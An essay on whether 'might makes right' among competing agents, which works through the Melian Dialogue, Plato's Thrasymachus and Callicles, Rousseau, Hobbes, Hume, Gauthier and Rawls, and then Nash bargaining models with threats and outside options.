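# Whether might makes right among intelligent agents over the long run

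## The claim, its three readings and the siege of Melos

"Might makes right" is a saying about parties who want different things and have no court or government above them to settle the matter. Some people use it to mean that winning such a conflict puts the winner in the right. More often, people mean that the stronger side will get its way, right or wrong. A few mean that only the strong will remain after enough rounds of conflict. The English phrase dates back to at least the sixteenth century. The most quoted version of the idea is much older and comes from an Athenian attack on the island of Melos in 416 BC.

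### Melos and Athens, 416 to 404 BC

Athens and Sparta fought the Peloponnesian War from 431 to 404 BC, each at the head of an alliance of Greek cities. Melos was a Spartan colony and the one sizeable island in the Aegean that Athens did not control. It tried to stay neutral, though an inscription lists a Melian gift of about 12.5 kg of silver to the Spartan war fund. Nobody knows whether the gift came before or after Athens sent 2,000 men to raid the island in 426. A year or two after the raid, Athens demanded a tribute of fifteen talents, roughly 390 kg of silver. Melos did not pay, and Athens, busy with Sparta, did nothing about it.

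In the summer of 416 the Athenians returned with 38 ships and some 3,400 soldiers, and they sent envoys before doing any damage. Thucydides presents the talks as a dialogue in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Richard Crawley's translation, 1914 edition). He was in exile at the time and heard none of the talks, so the speeches are his reconstruction.

The envoys began by ruling out any talk of justice. They said that arguments about right matter only where neither side can overpower the other, and that everywhere else "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute. The Melian leaders refused. They argued that if Athens attacked one neutral city, every other neutral would expect to be next and would turn against it. They also said that war is unpredictable and smaller forces sometimes win, that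 the gods would favour the just side, and that the Spartans, their kin, would come to their aid, if only out of shame.

The envoys answered each argument. They said they were worried about restless islanders, not neutral cities on the mainland, and that leaving Melos alone would look like weakness to the peoples Athens already ruled. They said that relying on hope was safe only for those with reserves to spare, and that the gods also ruled wherever they could. They argued that a prospective ally considers the balance of forces before the goodwill of whoever is asking, and that the Spartans would not cross a sea that Athens held. They were right about the Spartans, who sent nobody.

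So the Athenians built a wall round the city. The defenders twice broke into the Athenian lines and once got some food in. Then reinforcements arrived, someone inside betrayed the city, and in the winter Melos surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists of their own on the island.

The following year Athens sent a great expedition to conquer Sicily, and lost it. Thucydides writes that neutral cities now felt they should volunteer against Athens, since it would probably have attacked them next if it had won in Sicily, and that Athens's subjects were ready to revolt, even beyond their ability to do so. This is close to what the Melians had predicted, though he does not mention them here.

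In 405 the Spartan admiral Lysander defeated the Athenians at Aegospotami. Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* explains that Athens then no longer controlled the sea and could not import food. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because the Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and other small peoples. Lysander brought the surviving Melians home. Plutarch's *Life of Lysander* says that all the Greeks watched this and several of his other measures with pleasure. Melos now belonged to Sparta, however, so the Melians did not fully regain their independence.

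Athens held out for months while people starved. When its ambassadors came to Sparta with full authority to negotiate, Corinth and Thebes argued for destroying the city. The Spartans declined to enslave a city that had done Greece great service in the Persian wars. They required Athens to pull down its long walls, hand over all but twelve of its ships, take back its exiles and follow Sparta in war. Xenophon describes the victors tearing down the walls to the music of flute-girls, believing that Greek freedom began that day.

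People who think that strength settles things can point to the first half of this story. The Melians staked their city on luck, the gods and a distant ally, and lost it within months. They can point to the second half as well, since it was a blockade that brought Athens to terms. Their opponents ask what Athenian strength had been good for. Melos posed no real threat to Athens, and its destruction did not change the course of the war, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* observes. Whatever fear the massacre put into other subject cities did not outlast the defeat in Sicily. And Sparta, with Athens helpless in front of it, took less than it could have. (A suspicious reader may wonder whether Sparta wanted a living Athens as a check on Corinth and Thebes. Xenophon gives only the honourable reason.)

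Melos cannot settle the dispute, then, and part of the trouble is that the disputants are often answering different questions.

### Three readings

It is hard to tell from the famous line alone which question its users have in mind. First Things' *What Would Thucydides Say?*, discussing a review by the classicist Mary Beard, notes that some of the most memorable sentences in the English Thucydides owe their polish to Crawley, who smoothed out very difficult Greek. In The Conversation's *Mark Carney invoked Thucydides at Davos* (2026), Neville Morley, another classicist, renders the line more awkwardly as "such things as are possible, the superior exact and the weak give up." Morley also says that people use the line to describe how the world works, to tell the weak to submit, and to condemn unchecked power. All of them claim Thucydides' authority, although the words belong to his characters.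 Even the characters may not have believed them, since they were trying to frighten Melos into surrendering without a fight.

Politicians keep returning to the thought. Morley, in *Thucydides Traps*, hears an echo of it in Woodrow Wilson, who asked in 1918 whether the strong should "do as they will and the weak suffer without redress". Wilson wanted the answer to be no. Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, came closer to saying yes in January 2026. Axios' *Miller says no one would stop U.S. from seizing Greenland* (2026) reports that he called strength, force and power "the iron laws of the world" in remarks on Venezuela, and added that nobody would fight the United States over Greenland. Two weeks later the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, described how Canada was adapting to the end of the rules-based order. He also quoted the Greek line and,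 in the passage that The Conversation reprints, complained that people present it "as inevitable".

Three different claims are in play here.

The **moral reading** is that winning, or being able to win, makes an outcome just. Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, comes close to this when he calls justice the interest of the stronger.

The **outcome reading** is the claim that the more powerful party gets its way, whatever is just. Miller's remarks fall under this reading, and the envoys' remarks at Melos probably do too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the envoys to equate right with might, but they had just told the Melians that they would not bother with pretences about their right to an empire. That sounds more like dropping the subject of justice than claiming it was on their side.

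The **selection reading** is that long competition leaves only agents and values that are good at gaining power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a version of it in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), where he asks whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition with other values. This question makes sense only if might and right are distinct concepts.

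People easily slide from one of these claims to another, but one can be true while the others are false. Suppose the defenders of trial by combat were correct that winning the duel puts the victor in the right. The moral reading would then be true of that society. The outcome reading might still be false, because the weaker fighter sometimes wins with a lucky blow, and the selection reading might be false because the losers' families, and their values, carry on as before.

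In another case, a large country and a small neighbour quarrel every few years over fishing grounds, and the large country always gets its way. Nobody thinks this is fair, not even the large country's own citizens. After five centuries, both countries still exist and have the same aims they started with. Only the outcome reading is true in this case.

The selection reading could hold on its own in a market where honest courts decide every dispute on its merits, whatever the size of the parties. Suppose some owners spend their profits on their children or on cathedrals, while others reinvest all of theirs. After a century or two, the reinvestors would own nearly everything and could withhold what everyone else needs. This would happen without a strong party ever overriding a weak one, and nobody would have to think the result just.

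Evidence for one reading is therefore not by itself evidence for the others. The massacre at Melos bears on the outcome reading. Drawing any conclusion about selection would require many more cases over a much longer period, and no number of cases would establish the moral reading.

### The argument for power, and the reply

The most ambitious claim about outcomes, which combines the outcome and selection readings, is that power decides what competing agents get and in the long run must do so.

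An *agent* is anything that pursues goals and takes into account what others may do when choosing its actions. People, states, firms and some AI systems are all agents. *Power* is the capacity to take, destroy or withhold what others want, whether or not the agent ever uses it. An army is a form of power, and so is control of the harbour through which a city's grain arrives. An observer can assess power before a contest by counting ships, money and dependable allies. This matters because if "power" just meant whatever the winner turned out to have, the claim that the powerful always win would be true by definition and uninformative.

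With that in place, the argument goes as follows:

1. Agents with different goals want many of the same scarce things.
2. Where nobody can enforce terms on them, what the others could take or destroy limits what each agent gets.
3. Agents that disregard this limit, and settlements that disregard it, pay in waste or elimination.
4. Over the long run these losses accumulate, so that the agents and settlements that remain reflect power.

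The argument starts from scarcity. Agents with completely different final goals can still need the same land, money or energy to achieve them. Premise 2 is familiar from international relations, where *realists* start from the fact that states have no government above them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each state must then look after its own survival, and power is central to relations between states.

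The case for premise 3 rests on the idea of an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Suppose a treaty gives a strong state much less than it could seize, even after the cost of seizing it. Keeping that treaty is not an equilibrium, because the strong state does better by tearing it up. Either the parties see this coming and adjust the terms, or they fight, and the fight uses up things that both of them wanted. (An equilibrium need not be pleasant. Two neighbours who both keep expensive garrisons may be in one, if neither dares to disband first.)

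Premise 4 is then mostly arithmetic, because small losses compound. An agent that loses 2 per cent of its resources a year relative to its rivals falls to 13 per cent of its former relative size after a century, and to about 0.03 per cent after four centuries.

This is a serious argument. But a critic can resist it at every premise.

Agents with different goals often want different things, and then they can trade. A contest is *zero-sum* when whatever one side gains the other loses, as in dividing a fixed pot of money. It is *positive-sum* when some outcome would leave everyone better off than they would otherwise be. Even the confrontation at Melos was positive-sum. The envoys themselves said that the Melians would escape the worst by submitting, and that Athens would gain by not destroying them. Athens ended up with an island that it had to populate with its own colonists. When there is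 this much to gain from a living partner, a useful agent has something to bargain with even if it has no fleet. A defender of the argument may answer that usefulness is also power, since a useful agent can withhold its services. Power can be defined that way, but then a party with few arms can still be powerful, and "the strong get their way" no longer means what Miller or the envoys meant by it.

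Under premise 2, what others could take or destroy rules out some divisions of the goods but leaves many possible. Something else, perhaps habit, reputation or negotiating skill, has to determine which of those results. Power also depends less on the individual agent than the argument suggests, because so much of it consists of other agents' willingness to help. Allies and islanders supplied nearly half of the heavy infantry that Athens landed on Melos. Eleven years later the Athenians were under siege themselves, with no allies and no ships. Carney, the Prime Minister of Canada, makes this kind of case for countries like his own. According to his office's summary, he argues that middle powers are not powerless in an era of great power rivalry.

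As for premise 3, agents that rely too heavily on power also suffer for it. An agent that takes whatever it can gives the others a reason to combine against it, as the neutral cities of Greece did once Athens had stumbled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it utopian to ignore power and equally blind to rely on it alone. In *Getting Might Right*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that "the mere exercise of power is not self-sustaining"; American strength has rested on a resilient economy, foreign talent and investment, alliances and the rule of law, and a government can erode these while exercising its power.

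The compounding in premise 4 can equally favour the unarmed agent. If one agent spends 3 per cent of its resources a year on arms it never needs, and an unarmed neighbour loses 1 per cent a year to raiders, the neighbour pulls steadily ahead. Whether arming or being raided uses up more resources depends on the place, the period and the available weapons.

"The long run" can refer to how long a competition lasts or to how far ahead the competitors look. An agent has a *long horizon* when it gives later gains and losses nearly the same weight as present ones. Economists express this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of whatever happens one period later. With a yearly factor of 0.99, a disaster eleven years away, the time between Melos and Aegospotami, counts for about 90 per cent of the same disaster today. With a factor of 0.5 it counts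 for 0.05 per cent, and an Athenian with that outlook had little reason to worry about what neutral cities might do later. Selection can run for centuries among agents that never look past the next harvest. Agents that do look further may keep a peace that short-sighted ones would break, so an appeal to "the long run" does not automatically favour the argument for power.

### What "necessary" demands

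The Athenian envoys at Melos said that gods and men rule wherever they can, by a necessary law of their nature that existed before them and would last for ever. This is a stronger claim than that the strong usually rule, and Miller makes a similar one when he speaks of iron laws.

A claim of this kind is *necessary* if it is true under every condition that competing agents could face, which is a stronger requirement than being common or likely. These conditions include how much an agent loses by seizing things, how many agents there are, whether they meet once or indefinitely, which of them can bind themselves to a promise, and how accurately each knows its rivals' strength. If power necessarily determines what each agent gets, it must do so in every combination of these conditions.

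The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on the claim's defenders. History can show that the strong have mostly had their way, but not that they must. A critic needs only one set of conditions that agents could really be in, where they compete without an enforcer for as long as one likes and something other than power settles who gets what. Critics sometimes make too much of such a case, which refutes only the claim of necessity. The strong may still get their way nine times in ten, and an agent making plans would need to account for that.

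The exchange between Miller and Froman shows how hard it can be to say whether a law has failed. Froman concedes that the iron laws held for most of human history, but he objects that after two world wars governments chose to move away from them. If they succeeded even for a few decades, the laws were not iron. A defender of Miller can reply that American power held up the postwar order the whole time, so the strong were still getting their way and merely happened to want rules. This reply is partly right. American power explains why the United States was in a position to choose, but not why a country that could have taken more chose a system of rules that, as Froman says, might have constrained it as well as its rivals.

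## Whether winning can make an outcome just

Discussions of the moral reading, that winning makes an outcome just, usually start with the first book of Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930). Socrates is talking about justice with friends when Thrasymachus, a professional teacher of rhetoric, loses patience and interrupts.

### Thrasymachus

Thrasymachus says that justice is "the advantage of the stronger". He argues that every government makes laws that suit it, so democracies make democratic laws and tyrants make tyrannical ones. The government then tells its subjects that obeying these laws is just, and it punishes them when they disobey. Since the government is the strongest party in any city, he concludes that what people call just is everywhere what benefits the stronger.

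He also says that justice is someone else's good. A just man pays more tax than an unjust man with the same property, gets less when a partnership breaks up, and neglects his own affairs while in office but gains nothing from the post. This is hard to reconcile with the slogan. A tyrant who robs his subjects does what is good for the stronger, so by the slogan he acts justly, but he isn't serving anyone else's good. Thrasymachus himself calls tyranny the most complete form of injustice and recommends it.

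Scholars disagree about what Thrasymachus meant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)* describes one group who take the slogan as his central claim and so think he believes the strong rule by natural right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* leans towards reading him as debunking justice rather than defining it. On that reading, he uses "justice" in its ordinary Greek sense of keeping the law and not taking more than one's share, and he argues that people who behave this way are dupes of whoever made the law. This makes much better sense of his praise for tyrants, whom he calls perfectly unjust, because someone who thought winning made an outcome just could not describe the most successful winners that way. It also means that the most famous spokesman for "might makes right" probably did not believe it, at least as a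 moral claim.

Socrates still treats the slogan as a definition, and begins by pointing out that rulers make mistakes. Thrasymachus has agreed that it is just to obey the rulers, and also that rulers sometimes order things that are bad for themselves. Subjects who carry out such an order act justly while harming the stronger, which contradicts the definition. Cleitophon, one of the listeners, suggests that the just may be whatever the stronger *believes* to be to his advantage. Thrasymachus rejects this, saying that a doctor who misjudges a patient is not, strictly speaking, a doctor at that moment, and that a ruler who misjudges his own interest is not a ruler.

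Socrates wins this exchange. Thrasymachus avoids the contradiction only by giving up what made his claim plausible, that it described actual governments. If laws are just only when the ruler makes no mistake, then a powerful government that often makes mistakes has few just laws. Thrasymachus would have done better to accept Cleitophon's repair, on which whatever the strong order is just, even when they order it by mistake. Socrates has so far said nothing that refutes that view.

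Socrates then takes up the comparison with doctors, who he says work for the good of the body and not of medicine. A ship's pilot likewise looks after the sailors. A ruler in the strict sense would therefore look after the people he rules, who are the weaker party. Thrasymachus asks whether Socrates has a nurse, since he needs someone to wipe his nose and teach him the difference between the shepherd and the sheep. Shepherds, he says, fatten their flocks for the owner's good and their own.

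Thrasymachus has the stronger argument here. Socrates has shown that some skills serve those they are practised on, but not that ruling is one of them. Hunters, for example, know a great deal about deer but do not use that knowledge for the deer's benefit. Socrates answers that shepherding as such cares only for the sheep, and that the shepherd's profit comes from a separate skill of earning wages. Perhaps so, but the sheep are still slaughtered. Another of his arguments from the crafts, that a musician does not try to outdo other musicians, is confusing in its details, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says. But it does challenge Thrasymachus's underlying assumption that life is a zero-sum contest, since one musician can play in tune without preventing another from doing so.

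Socrates also argues that even a gang of thieves gets nowhere unless its members are just to one another. This is a correct and important point about power, since a city that means to enslave its neighbours needs soldiers who do not rob each other. But thieves who keep faith among themselves still rob travellers, and do so more efficiently. They need not even be very fair to each other. If the chief takes half the loot and the rest put up with it, the gang can work perfectly well. Socrates goes on to say that injustice divides a single soul as it divides a gang, which would count against the tyrant too. He admits shortly afterwards that he has been arguing about the benefits of justice without having established what justice is.

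So Socrates refutes the definition but not most of the cynicism behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing later in the *Republic* rejects the charge that those in power in every existing society abuse the language of justice for their own benefit.

### Callicles

Callicles, in Plato's *Gorgias* (W.R.M. Lamb's translation, 1925), is a more sincere advocate of the moral reading. He is an Athenian aristocrat with political ambitions, whom Plato may have invented. He agrees with Thrasymachus that laws serve the people who make them, but he says the weak make them, because there are more of them. In his view, the weak cannot compete with abler men, so they call it unjust to want more than an equal share and are glad to settle for equality themselves. He considers this a fraud, because among animals and among states the stronger rule the weaker and have more, which he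 says is right by nature. His examples are Xerxes, the Persian king who invaded Greece, and Xerxes' father, who invaded Scythia.

Modern readers tend to object that Callicles infers how things ought to be from how they are, a step that the Scottish philosopher David Hume made notorious. Plato could not easily make this objection, since he also appealed to nature. Instead, he has Socrates say that Callicles should have looked at the order of the heavens rather than at predators. A simpler difficulty is that both of the Persian invasions Callicles uses as examples failed.

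The most important reply here is Socrates' cross-examination of Callicles, who says that "stronger", "superior" and "better" all mean the same. Socrates asks whether the many are by nature superior to the one. Callicles has just complained that the many keep the one in check, so he answers "Of course". It follows that the rules of the many are the rules of the superior, and therefore of the better, which makes them fair by nature. But the many hold that equal shares are just and that it is worse to do wrong than to suffer it. By Callicles' own standard, then, equality is just by nature as well as by law.

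Callicles angrily asks whether Socrates thinks that whatever a pack of slaves says is law, even if they are good for nothing except perhaps their muscles. Plato has him explain that by "better" he meant more excellent and wiser. He says that one wise man may be superior to ten thousand fools, and should rule them and have more than they do. Socrates asks what the wise man should have more of. He asks whether the best weaver should own the largest coat, whether the shoemaker should wear the biggest shoes, and whether a doctor in charge of the food should eat the most, even if he has the weakest stomach in the room. Callicles dismisses these questions as nonsense.

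In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates jokes that the best shoemaker should have the most shoes, and his fair point is that being good at something does not settle how much of it one should get. He also argues that the many are stronger than the few, so by Callicles' own standard their belief in equality is just. This refutes the claim that strength makes right. It does not show that equality is just, because it borrows its premise from Callicles, but it does show that the premise favours whoever holds power, which in Athens was the crowd. Callicles wanted to say that the crowd had wronged its natural masters. He could only say so if the masters had a right they lacked the strength to enforce, and such a right must come from something other than strength. Once he retreats to wisdom and excellence, he has a theory of merit, possibly a bad one, under which the deserving party can lose.

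### Rousseau on force and duty

Neither of these exchanges refutes the view Cleitophon offered Thrasymachus, that the strong make a thing right simply by commanding it. The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau challenges this view in a short chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He begins by explaining why anyone would want such a doctrine. Even the strongest man is never strong enough to stay master for ever unless he turns his strength into right and other people's obedience into duty.

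Rousseau argues that strength cannot make an outcome just. People yield to force out of necessity, or at most prudence, and it is hard to see how yielding could be a duty. If force did create right, whoever overcame the first force would inherit its right, and anyone who could disobey safely would be entitled to disobey. Such a right would vanish as soon as the force did, so the word "right" adds nothing to the word "force". To the reply that all power comes from God, he answers that all sickness does too, and nobody thinks it wrong to send for the doctor. Someone robbed at gunpoint must hand over his purse, but Rousseau doubts that conscience would oblige him to give it up if he could keep it.

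An opponent might accept that such rights come and go, since some rights do lapse. A tenant's right to a house, for example, ends with the lease. But while the lease runs, the tenant has a right to the house even if a gang has thrown him out, and this is what makes the right worth mentioning. If right always followed force, nobody could have a right to something that a stronger party was holding, and saying that the victor was in the right would only mean that he won. This seems to be Rousseau's real point.

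His opponent could argue that victory gives the winner a lasting title, as the winner of a judicial duel might keep the disputed field even when old and feeble. This would be a genuine right, because it outlives the strength that won it. But it depends on a rule that winners may keep what they win, and the winner's strength does not make that rule binding. The people bound by it must have agreed to it or have some other reason to respect it.

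Rousseau finds one such reason in the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, whom he accuses of constantly deriving right from fact. In this argument, a victor has the right to kill the defeated, so they may buy their lives with their freedom, and both sides gain. Rousseau replies that war is a relation between states, so soldiers who lay down their arms are no longer enemies and nobody has a right to kill them. Sparing them therefore gives the victor no claim to their freedom. A conquered people has to obey its master only as far as he can force it to, and the two remain at war. On this view, the surviving Melians owed Athens nothing and wronged nobody by going home eleven years after the siege.

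### Justice among those who can hurt or help

Some philosophers deny that might makes right but still think that justice depends on power. The idea goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon restates the case against justice. He says that people would like to wrong others and get away with it, but they lose more by being wronged than they gain by doing wrong. So they agree not to wrong each other, and call the agreement justice. On this account, someone powerful enough to do wrong without ever suffering it would be mad to join the agreement.

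The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes built a political theory on a similar thought. He held that without a government, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. By a "right" he meant only that a person has no obligation to hold back. People give up most of this liberty because none of them is strong enough to use it, since even a weak man can kill a strong one. But a being with "irresistible power" would have no reason to give it up, so it would keep the right to rule that everyone started with. Hobbes thought this is why God may rule and afflict human beings as he pleases, and he noted that God answers Job's complaints by describing his own power rather than Job's sins.

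This gives human conquerors very little support, although it sounds like the moral reading. In Hobbes's account, power does not create the right. Everyone else has to surrender it because they are weak, and no human being is strong enough to keep it. Hobbes even says that a conqueror's dominion over the people he has beaten comes from their promise to obey him, not from his victory. But he counts a promise made in fear of death as binding, and Rousseau's robber is a good reason to doubt that.

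Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), reaches a related conclusion from the usefulness of justice. He argues that rules about property and promises exist because people are better off when everyone keeps them, and that the rules do not bind where they would be useless. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will keep them afloat, and a decent man who finds himself among ruffians may arm himself with any sword in reach, whoever owns it.

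Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among human beings, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment, however badly provoked. He thinks the laws of humanity would require people to treat them gently, but people would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing, since they would hold whatever they had only by permission. He says this is plainly how humans stand towards animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine they stood in the same position towards American Indians, and that in many countries men have reduced women to something like the creatures' position, although women can commonly break up the men's alliance by charm and social skill.

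Hume says that when an overwhelmingly strong party takes what it likes from such creatures, the question of justice does not arise, whereas the moral reading would call the result just. He adds that the taking may still be inhumane. In his account, power determines who comes under the rules of justice, but the rules themselves are based on usefulness. They secure to each person, however strong or weak, what he has made, inherited or received by promise, because this encourages work and trade.

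The most developed modern theory of this kind is David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier asks what limits on their behaviour rational people would accept if each cared only about their own interests. He argues that they would accept limits that leave everyone better off than if all did as they pleased, and that morality is the set of limits they would agree on. He says people keep to the agreement even when they could gain by cheating, because others can often tell who is reliable and will deal only with those who are.

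Gauthier argues that people may not bring to a bargain anything they gained by making someone else worse off. He illustrates the reason with a story about masters who offer to put away their whips if their slaves will go on serving voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since whips and overseers are expensive and beatings hurt. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves see no reason to go on serving. Terms that rest on coercion do not hold when the coercion stops, which is close to what Rousseau said about conquered peoples. This may not settle the matter, however. If the masters can easily bring back the whips, the former slaves have an excellent reason to keep serving, and Gauthier's ban on coercion then looks more like a moral conviction than a result of the bargain.

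### Those with nothing to bargain with

The standard objection to all these views is that they leave the powerless unprotected. Infants, animals, people with severe disabilities and generations not yet born can neither threaten anyone nor offer much in return for good treatment. Gauthier accepts that they fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit, but his critics regard this as a refutation. Most people think robbing someone is worse when the victim is helpless, but under these theories the victim's helplessness means the robbery is not unjust.

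Hume would reply that justice is not the whole of morality, and that the laws of humanity still apply. This is true of his theory, but he also gives evidence against relying on those laws. He writes that Europeans who felt far superior to the Indians threw off the restraints "of justice, and even of humanity".

A better answer is that the powerless can have rights under rules they had no part in making. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, gives the example of children, who don't make laws but can hold rights under the laws that adults agree on. She suggests reading Hume charitably, as saying only that the powerless cannot *depend* on the rules of the powerful to protect them. Contractarians, who explain morality as an agreement, can add reasons why the powerful would often include the powerless. Parents care about their children and will insist that the rules protect them. Everyone has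 been an infant, most people will be frail one day, and a state that is strong now may be weak in a century, so it is prudent to have rules that one could bear to live under when weak.

These are good reasons, but they cover only those whom somebody strong loves and those whose position somebody strong may come to occupy. They do nothing for an animal that nobody is fond of, or for a despised people whose neighbours are sure they will never share its misfortunes. John Rawls changed the contract in a way that can protect these too, although even he had doubts about how far it covers animals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the parties choose principles without knowing their own talents or social position. But people who do not know whether they are strong cannot use their strength, so justice no longer depends on power. A contractarian who still wants it to depend on power has to admit that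 his theory explains why agents who can hurt or help each other have reason to behave justly, but is at best part of an account of what they owe to everyone else.

### What is left for the defender

Someone who gives up the moral reading can still say that the strong get their way, that governments write the laws to suit themselves, and that they call the result justice. The explanations Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier give for why agents accept rules also remain useful. If they are right, agents without a court above them will follow rules mostly when dealing with those who can hurt or help them, and anyone who can do neither will depend on kindness. This prediction may be accurate however unjust the outcomes are.

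He can no longer answer a complaint of injustice by pointing to the result. He also has to deal with Rousseau's opening remark. If the strongest need their subjects to believe that obedience is a duty, then beliefs about justice affect how much a ruler can do with a given number of soldiers. A province that thinks its governor has a right to collect taxes needs a smaller garrison than one that stops paying whenever the patrol leaves. Such beliefs are often a tool of the powerful, as the defender may say with Thrasymachus, but rulers do not control them completely. Subjects who have learned from their government that theft is unjust may come to call the government unjust, and someone who counted only its ships and money would not foresee this.

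## How power enters a bargain

Agents in conflict often talk before they fight, as the Athenians did when they offered Melos terms before besieging it. Many settle, so the claim that the stronger side gets its way is partly a claim about the terms of settlements. Economic models show exactly where strength changes those terms. They also show that other factors change them, and a weak party may have plenty of these.

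### Dividing the gains

The standard model of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating in more than one way. He assumed that they are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. The *disagreement point* is what each of them gets if they make no deal.

Nash did not try to describe the haggling in this paper. He laid down four conditions that a solution should meet:

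- The units in which one measures each party's satisfaction make no difference.
- The parties never settle on a deal when another would be better for both.
- Taking away deals that they would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal they choose.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both sides gain the same.

He then proved that only one rule meets all four. The rule is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

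Suppose two towns can earn 100 between them by sharing a harbour. Without a deal, the larger town would earn 30 and the smaller one 10. If the larger town gets x from the deal, the two gains are x − 30 and 90 − x. Their product is largest when they are equal, at x = 60, so the larger town gets 60 and the smaller gets 40. If the larger town could earn 50 on its own, the product of x − 50 and 90 − x would be largest at x = 70, and the split would be 70 and 30.

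Strength affects the bargain here only through the disagreement point. The larger town does better because it has less to lose if talks fail, but the towns still share equally whatever they gain by agreeing. An extra 20 outside the deal therefore adds only 10 to a town's share within it. The split is the same whether the larger town would earn its 50 by seizing fishing grounds with gunboats or by building its own jetty.

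Even if neither side has any strength, the shares can be unequal. Suppose neither town would earn anything without a deal, and one of them is so poor that it values money by its square root, so that 100 is twice as good as 25. The product of the values the towns place on their shares is then largest when the poor town takes a third. The poor town settles for less because it is more afraid of ending up with nothing, even though nobody has threatened it.

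"Might" is an imprecise word here because it covers at least four things that can improve an agent's terms: force, good alternatives elsewhere, patience, and the ability to commit itself. Strong agents often have all four, but the physically weaker party sometimes has better alternatives, more patience, or a greater ability to commit itself.

### Force

Nash's first paper left out force by assuming that neither party could affect the other without the other's consent. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Either can refuse to trade, but neither can take the other's goods.

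In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to parties who can threaten each other. Each side first chooses a threat and binds itself to carry it out if the talks fail. The new disagreement point is the outcome if both carry out their threats, and the parties then divide the gains as before.

In the example of the two towns, the larger would earn 30 and the smaller 10 if they went their separate ways. Now the larger town threatens to block the channel if there is no deal, which would cost it 10 and the smaller town 30. The disagreement point moves to 20 and −20, and the split moves from 60 and 40 to 70 and 30. The larger town gains 10 without ever blocking the channel. In general, when both sides value each extra unit of money as much as the last, a threat is worth half the difference between the harm it would do and what it would cost to carry out.

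The smaller town can make a threat too. Suppose it could sink a barge in the harbour mouth, which would cost it 5 and the larger town 25. If it alone made a threat, the split would be 50 and 50. If both towns make their threats and the harms add up, the disagreement point is −5 and −25, and the split is 60 and 40, the same as with no threats. Each town had a reason to make its threat whatever the other did, but together the threats leave the split unchanged and make a breakdown in the talks much worse for both towns.

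This is the best support bargaining theory offers for the view that power decides things. It explains how a fleet that never leaves port can affect the tribute that islands pay, and why someone who looked only for violence would miss the fleet's effect. But the larger town's boats matter only to the extent that the harm they can do exceeds the cost of using them, and that harm has to be weighed against what the smaller town can do in return. A small mountain country may have more usable force in a particular quarrel than a neighbour with an army ten times as large, if the neighbour's only railway to the sea runs through a tunnel that a few engineers could blow up.

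The smaller town may also not believe the threat, since once the talks have failed, the larger town would lose 10 by blocking the channel and gain nothing. If the smaller town expects it to back down, the threat is worthless. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that threats are binding. John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 economics prize with him, points out in a seminar that Kuhn and colleagues held on Nash's work that irrevocable threats require players who can fully commit. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

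Some economists think Nash's rule gives power too small a role. In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics ask why power should fix the disagreement point but have no effect on how the parties divide the rest. They imagine two siblings dividing an inheritance of ten euros. Going to court would use up seven euros in lawyers' fees and other costs, leaving two euros for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. If they settle under Nash's rule instead, they split the seven euros they save equally and get 5.50 and 4.50.

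Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings should first guarantee each other what they would get in court, two euros for the stronger and one for the weaker. That leaves seven in dispute. Fighting over those seven would again give them two and one, so they should guarantee those sums as well, and so on until nothing remains. The stronger sibling ends up with about 6.67 euros and the weaker with 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio as in court. If the two towns settled their quarrel in steps like this, and fighting always gave them shares in a ratio of three to one, the larger would get 75 instead of 60.

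This account is right only if the parties can settle part of their dispute for good and still fight over the rest on the same terms. Siblings with lawyers can perhaps do that, but a country whose only weapon is to blow up a tunnel cannot, because it can do so only once. Even on this account, which gives power more influence over the outcome, the weaker sibling gets a third of the money.

### Outside options

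An *outside option* is what a party can get by leaving and dealing with somebody else. Esteban and Sákovics mention the buyer in a bazaar who fails to agree on a price and goes to the next shop. A shopkeeper who used to be a wrestler still has to offer a frail old man a good price if twenty other shops sell the same carpet, because the old man's bargaining power comes from how little he needs this particular seller.

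An outside option can affect a bargain differently from a disagreement payoff. Suppose the two towns are about to settle on 60 and 40, and a third town offers the smaller one 35 to move its boats there permanently. The larger town knows the smaller one would not give up 40 for 35, so the offer doesn't change the terms. An offer of 45 would, because the larger town would have to match it. If the smaller town could instead collect the 35 each year while the talks dragged on, the 35 would be its disagreement payoff, and under Nash's rule it would get 52.50 from the deal.

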